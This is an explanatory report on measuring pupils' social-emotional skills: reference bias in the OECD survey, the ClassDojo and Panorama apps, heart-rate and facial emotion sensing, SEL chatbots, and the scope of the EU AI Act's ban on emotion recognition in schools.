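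A study in a large US school district helped explain why. Students rated themselves as less conscientious when their classmates had higher grades, but the grades of schoolmates who shared no academic classes with them made no difference. The researchers also asked students how many hours someone in their year would mean by "a lot of homework". Those with higher-achieving classmates gave a larger number.

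In the third study, Lira and colleagues followed 1,278 students from 15 US charter schools. Among students at the same school, those who rated themselves higher in grit were more likely to graduate from college within six years. But schools with higher average grit scores had lower college graduation rates. Some of the students also took a behavioural test in which they could either do simple subtraction or play games and watch videos. Those who solved more problems were more likely to graduate, and so were students at schools with higher average results on the test.

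Lira and colleagues estimate that having classmates one standard deviation above average in achievement lowers a student's self-rating by 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. That would be 10 to 20 points on the OECD's scale. Differences in standards between countries could have a larger effect, though these studies did not measure it.

The evidence is not conclusive. None of the studies was an experiment, and 15 schools is a small sample for comparing schools. Strong classmates might also discourage some students from working hard, in which case their lower self-ratings would be accurate. The homework question and the behavioural test make this less likely to be the full explanation, but Lira and colleagues did not use both with the same students.

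Self-reports can still provide useful information about schools. The economist Kirabo Jackson and his colleagues found that Chicago high schools differed in how much they improved students' ratings of their own hard work. The schools that improved these ratings more also did more to increase students' chances of enrolling and staying in college.

The two findings are compatible. Jackson's team adjusted for students' earlier answers, which helps account for the standards they started with. If a good school also made its students stricter with themselves, reference bias would have hidden some of the improvement, and the link with college enrolment would have appeared despite it. The OECD cannot make the same adjustment because it questions a new sample of students in each round. A difference between two cities' averages could reflect their schools, their students or the standards students judge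 themselves by.

Researchers often try to correct for reference bias by asking students to rate imaginary pupils as well as themselves. Lira and colleagues note that this does not always work and recommend combining several methods and kinds of observer. Experienced teachers, for example, have seen many more children than a student has. The OECD gave up one of these checks when it dropped teachers' ratings in 2023.

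### What cities did with the results

The OECD's own examples partly support Williamson's warning that uses of the survey would spread. In Sintra, Portugal, the city and the Gulbenkian Foundation gave groups of schools a "diagnosis report" on their students' skills. The schools had to identify their main weaknesses and draw up action plans, and the city hired a team to support them for two years. Yet the OECD excludes Sintra from its international averages because the city's data, which the schools used for these plans, did not meet the OECD's technical standards.

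The city of Helsinki worked with the university to produce dashboards for teachers and school leaders to follow students' progress. The aim was to reduce inequalities caused by social segregation. But if children in different neighbourhoods judge themselves by different standards, a dashboard built on self-reports could misstate the difference in skills between them.

Portuguese evaluators also used the 2019 questionnaires before and after 40 programmes for children and young people, and found improvements in several skills. Reference bias can affect before-and-after comparisons too. Lira and colleagues describe how people who took a course on interview skills then lowered their estimates of how good they had been at the start. A programme that teaches children what persistence involves might likewise lead them to rate their own persistence more harshly, which would make the programme look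 less effective than it was.

The OECD denies that it wants to create "another layer of top-down accountability". Its examples support the denial so far, since none involves penalties for schools or scores for named pupils, but the OECD chose them to show the survey's value. It also says it wants teachers and policymakers to look outward "to the next school, city or country", and reference bias is most likely to distort those comparisons.

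For the third round, the OECD has offered participating governments an optional service that would give each school a report on its own results, ideally through a dashboard. The service would involve surveying 80 to 85 students in each school instead of 35 to 40. The OECD also planned to report how many students fall below the minimum skill level "required to succeed and thrive in life". To do so, it would have to decide how much empathy or persistence a person needs, and then show that the threshold means the same in Warsaw as in Buenos Aires, a condition that none of the 2023 scales met.

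## Classroom software and sensors that claim to measure character and emotion

A teacher who uses ClassDojo, an American app for managing behaviour and messaging parents, can record that a pupil showed perseverance and show it on the classroom screen within a second, while governments in the third round of the OECD survey will wait until the end of 2027 for results. Williamson argues that firms with such products have become policy makers, because their software determines what schools record and reward before any government has ruled on it.

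### How an app can make policy

ClassDojo's default settings are the best evidence for this argument. In *Decoding ClassDojo* (2017), Williamson lists the categories under which teachers could award points: hard work, participating, helping others, teamwork, leadership, and "perseverance and grit". A teacher who kept these settings began rewarding grit whether or not a ministry had asked for it. Williamson borrows the term "fast policy" for ideas that reach schools this way, through companies, websites and experts. ClassDojo also made cartoons about growth mindset with the Stanford research centre of Carol Dweck, the psychologist who developed the idea, and reported more than 15 million views within six months.

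Teachers can change the categories and decide how many points each is worth. Co-founder Sam Chaudhary stressed this in an early interview, Education Next's *Checking Out ClassDojo*, and said the app was never meant to be "a data logging tool". The company has since moved closer to what its critics feared. ClassDojo's *Built for better behavior management* advertises a dashboard that tracks behaviour in every classroom across a school district, and its example shows 96 per cent positive behaviour. That percentage depends on what teachers choose to record, so a district could raise it by telling staff to praise more often, even if pupils behaved no differently.

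But ClassDojo markets the dashboard to districts that already follow PBIS, a framework for rewarding agreed behaviour that American schools adopted long before the app existed. In those districts a public authority chose the policy, and the software helps carry it out. Williamson's claim fits the app's early years better, when teachers signed up on their own. He also overstated the pressure on schools to measure character. In *Moulding student emotions through computational psychology* (2017), he wrote that the Every Student Succeeds Act obliged states to include a measure of non-cognitive learning, but the law had no such requirement.

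In 2016 ClassDojo counted more than 3 million teachers and 35 million children as users. By 2021 it had 51 million students, according to Vator's *How does ClassDojo make money* (2024). The company's recent claims about its reach differ slightly. The figure is 95 per cent of schools in a press release in EdTech Chronicle (January 2026), but 90 per cent of American schools that teach children up to about 14 in ClassDojo's *The world's largest community for helping kids thrive*.

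None of these figures shows how many teachers award points. *Beyond Behavior Management* (Cho, Barragán and Dueñas, 2025) describes how the app has shifted towards messages, class photos and instant translation, and notes that teachers can use it without awarding points.

### From a tap or an answer to a label

Panorama Education, a Boston company, runs questionnaires for school districts and displays the results on dashboards. It said in 2021 that it served 13 million students. Mightier, which grew out of research at Boston Children's Hospital, sells a heart-rate band that controls video games. The OECD's *Innovative tools for the direct assessment of social and emotional skills* reviews almost 60 behavioural tasks and digital games as alternatives to questionnaires, and also considers body sensors, virtual reality and AI.

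| Method | What it records | What people infer | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' points (ClassDojo) | A teacher's decision to tap a category | That a pupil is hard-working, kind or disruptive | Teachers, parents, school and district leaders |
| Questionnaires on dashboards (Panorama) | Pupils' answers about themselves | The level of a skill such as self-management | Teachers, counsellors, district staff |
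| Body signals (Mightier) | Heart rate | Agitation or calm | The child, parents, sometimes a therapist |
| Tasks, games and AI analysis | Choices, reaction times, speech or expressions | Persistence, empathy or an emotion | Mainly researchers so far |

Dani, an invented ten-year-old, has slept badly and stares out of the window during maths. Her teacher taps "off task", one of ClassDojo's default categories for behaviour that "needs work". Dani loses a point, the app plays a harsh sound, and her mother may get a notification on her phone. By Friday Dani has six positive entries and four negative ones, so her weekly chart is 60 per cent positive. The chart doesn't include anything about her sleep. A teacher who sees it next September may think Dani is difficult before meeting her.

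Suppose a pupil called Dani answers five of Panorama's questions about self-management, such as how often she came to class prepared. Each question has five possible answers, and Panorama usually reports the percentage of responses that fall in the top two. Dani chooses "often" twice and "sometimes" three times, so she scores 40 per cent. If her school offers extra help to everyone below 50 per cent, she is listed as a pupil with weak self-management, although one more "often" would have raised her score to 60 per cent and kept her off the list. She may also be judging herself against unusually organised classmates, which is the reference bias that affects the OECD's questionnaires.

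The label could still help Dani if a counsellor sees her name, asks what is wrong and learns about the bad nights, which neither score could reveal. It could harm her if staff treat 40 per cent as a fact about her character, or take the low ClassDojo score as independent confirmation. Dani may have rated herself harshly because she had seen the app mark her as off task for months.

### What teachers do with the points

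Lu, Marcu and colleagues interviewed 20 teachers in 2020 for *Coding Bias in the Use of Behavior Management Technologies* (2021). One teacher said that kindergarten pupils described themselves and each other by their ClassDojo results, as "a bad boy" or the child who was always on 100 per cent. Another said that some pupils gave up and aimed for a low score.

The teachers also explained that a point leaves out a lot. "Being disrespectful" might mean calling someone a name or throwing a chair. A child with ADHD could lose points for talking out of turn when she couldn't stop herself. Quiet pupils sometimes had hardly any entries because they did nothing that caught the teacher's attention. Two teachers said that they or their white colleagues were quicker to notice misbehaviour by Black pupils. In a school where staff share the data, one teacher's prejudice can affect how the next teacher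 greets a child.

Other teachers used the same records to see whether they were treating pupils fairly, which would have been harder with a paper notebook. One checked whether all her warnings that week had gone to Black boys. Another compared the points she gave a pupil with those from colleagues, and wondered whether she was being too tough.

These interviews show how points can turn into labels, but not how often this happens. Lu and colleagues recruited teachers partly through Reddit and Facebook, spoke to no pupils, and did not analyse the points themselves. Jamie Manolev of the University of South Australia interviewed only seven educators for a more recent study, described in EducationHQ's *ClassDojo harms teachers' behaviour management approach*. He concludes that the app's simple rewards and sanctions narrow the way teachers handle behaviour, though he thinks teachers who combine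 it with other methods probably avoid the worst of this.

People in schools are often less worried than researchers. Spencer Greenhalgh, Daniela DiGiacomo and Sarah Barriage studied what students and principals thought of ClassDojo. *new publication*, Greenhalgh's blog post about the work, reports that these students and principals did not always share academic critics' concerns. Cho and colleagues point out a weakness in the study, which is that the students were undergraduates remembering their school years.

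Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 teachers and 16 parents and found that messages and translation could bring families closer to schools. However, they left out a teacher who used only the behaviour features.

Australian teachers have shown similar independence with commercial SEL materials in general. They wanted to pick the best parts of several resources and saw little benefit in a prescriptive programme. Lions Quest Australia, which has an interest in selling such materials, funded that research, but the findings are still a reason to doubt that a product's design alone determines what happens in a classroom.

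### Pulses, faces and tasks

Sensors seem to avoid the distortions that teachers' prejudices and pupils' self-images can introduce. Williamson was already writing about them in Connected Learning Alliance's *Feeling Machines* (2015), which described bracelets that measure how well skin conducts electricity and webcams that track pupils' eyes and expressions. Many of his examples were prototypes or proposals, so they are better evidence of what developers hoped for than of what schools were using.

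Mightier infers fairly little from a child's heart rate. The child plays a game while wearing the band, and the game gets harder as her heart rate rises, until she calms herself, for instance by breathing slowly. The band's readings don't distinguish anger from excitement or the effects of running upstairs, but she can practise lowering her heart rate whatever the cause. In a small trial of an earlier version, researchers gave 40 young people with anger problems the same training and randomly assigned them to a game that responded to their heart rate or one that did not. Aggression fell more in the group whose game responded to heart rate. This supports using the game to treat such children, but gives no reason to rank a whole class by heart rate.

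Identifying an emotion from the body is much harder. In 2018 Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar responses, and found no distinctive bodily pattern for each emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the evidence on faces in 2019 and concluded that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make the face without feeling the emotion. Angry adults scowl less than a third of the time, on average, and people also scowl when they concentrate. Software that reads a frown as frustration could therefore misjudge a pupil who is concentrating.

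Facial expressions carry some information. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues reported a machine-learning analysis of 6 million videos from 144 countries, which found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world. But a tendency across millions of videos does not show what one child feels at a given moment. Better cameras will not solve this, because the link between face and feeling is itself uncertain. Inferring a lasting quality such as resilience from a face is even less reliable.

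Tasks have the advantage of recording what pupils do. *Innovative tools for the direct assessment of social and emotional skills* says such measures are urgently needed because researchers rely so heavily on questionnaires. For example, the subtraction task that Lira and colleagues used predicted college graduation even when they compared schools. But a person's score on a task can be unstable. When Ayse Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues retested 150 adults on measures of self-control, the typical questionnaire score had a reliability of about 0.7 and the typical task score only about 0.3. Much of that noise averages out across a large group, so tasks suit research on schools better than decisions about an individual such as Dani.

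### AI that talks to pupils

Most of the AI tools now entering SEL talk with pupils or help teachers plan. *AI Is Poised to Reshape Social-Emotional Learning. But for Better or Worse?* (Prothero, 2026) describes pupils using chatbots to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend or practise a job interview. A shy pupil can make repeated mistakes without embarrassment. Teachers use chatbots to find journal prompts or ideas for mindfulness exercises.

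The main educational worry is that pupils will let chatbots do the work they are supposed to be learning to do. David Adams, who runs the school support organisation Urban Assembly, calls this "emotional offload". If a chatbot writes Dani's apology, she may keep her friend without considering how the friend felt. Prothero reports no trial that compares practice with offloading, so both outcomes remain plausible.

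Software can also measure students through their conversations. Alongside, a wellness app for pupils in grades 4 to 12, alerts school staff when a chat suggests that a student may be in danger. To do this, the software must infer something about the student's state of mind, and an adult then acts on that inference. ClassDojo's AI assistant, Sidekick, instead suggests feedback to teachers. ClassDojo promises that it never stores data or trains on it, but Sidekick's suggestions could still influence which behaviour a teacher notices and records.

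Early warning is the best argument for tools that infer distress, because a pupil may type something at midnight that she would not tell a teacher. But these tools can also raise many false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle, which scans pupils' school accounts, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the district of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. A district might accept that rate to prevent a suicide, but it would be much harder to justify for finding pupils with low empathy, because a missed case is less urgent and nobody can easily check whether an alert was right.

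### What the EU ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban on inferring emotions to systems that use biometric data, meaning data that software derives from a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or way of typing. The clause containing the ban does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" does. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the Commission's reading, a school may not use a webcam system to infer whether pupils are interested in a lesson.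 It may use eye-tracking to see where they look during an online exam, provided the software does not infer emotion.

The exceptions are also narrow under the guidelines. Medical use means something like therapy, and safety means protecting life and health, so a school could not justify general monitoring of stress by calling it a well-being measure. A heart-rate game for a child in treatment would be more likely to qualify. The ban might not apply at all if the game's software responded to the child's pulse without inferring an emotion.

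Dani's ClassDojo points and Panorama answers fall outside the ban because a teacher or pupil enters them and the software only adds them up. AI that infers sadness from the words a pupil types also falls outside it, though making the same inference from her voice would be illegal unless an exception applied. EU data protection law still covers all these records. Williamson and Rutherford (2017) raised data protection questions about ClassDojo in *ClassDojo poses data protection concerns for parents*, when the app was becoming a social network for schools. But data protection law mainly governs how organisations handle personal data, so a school could comply with it and still mistake a tired child for one who lacks self-control.
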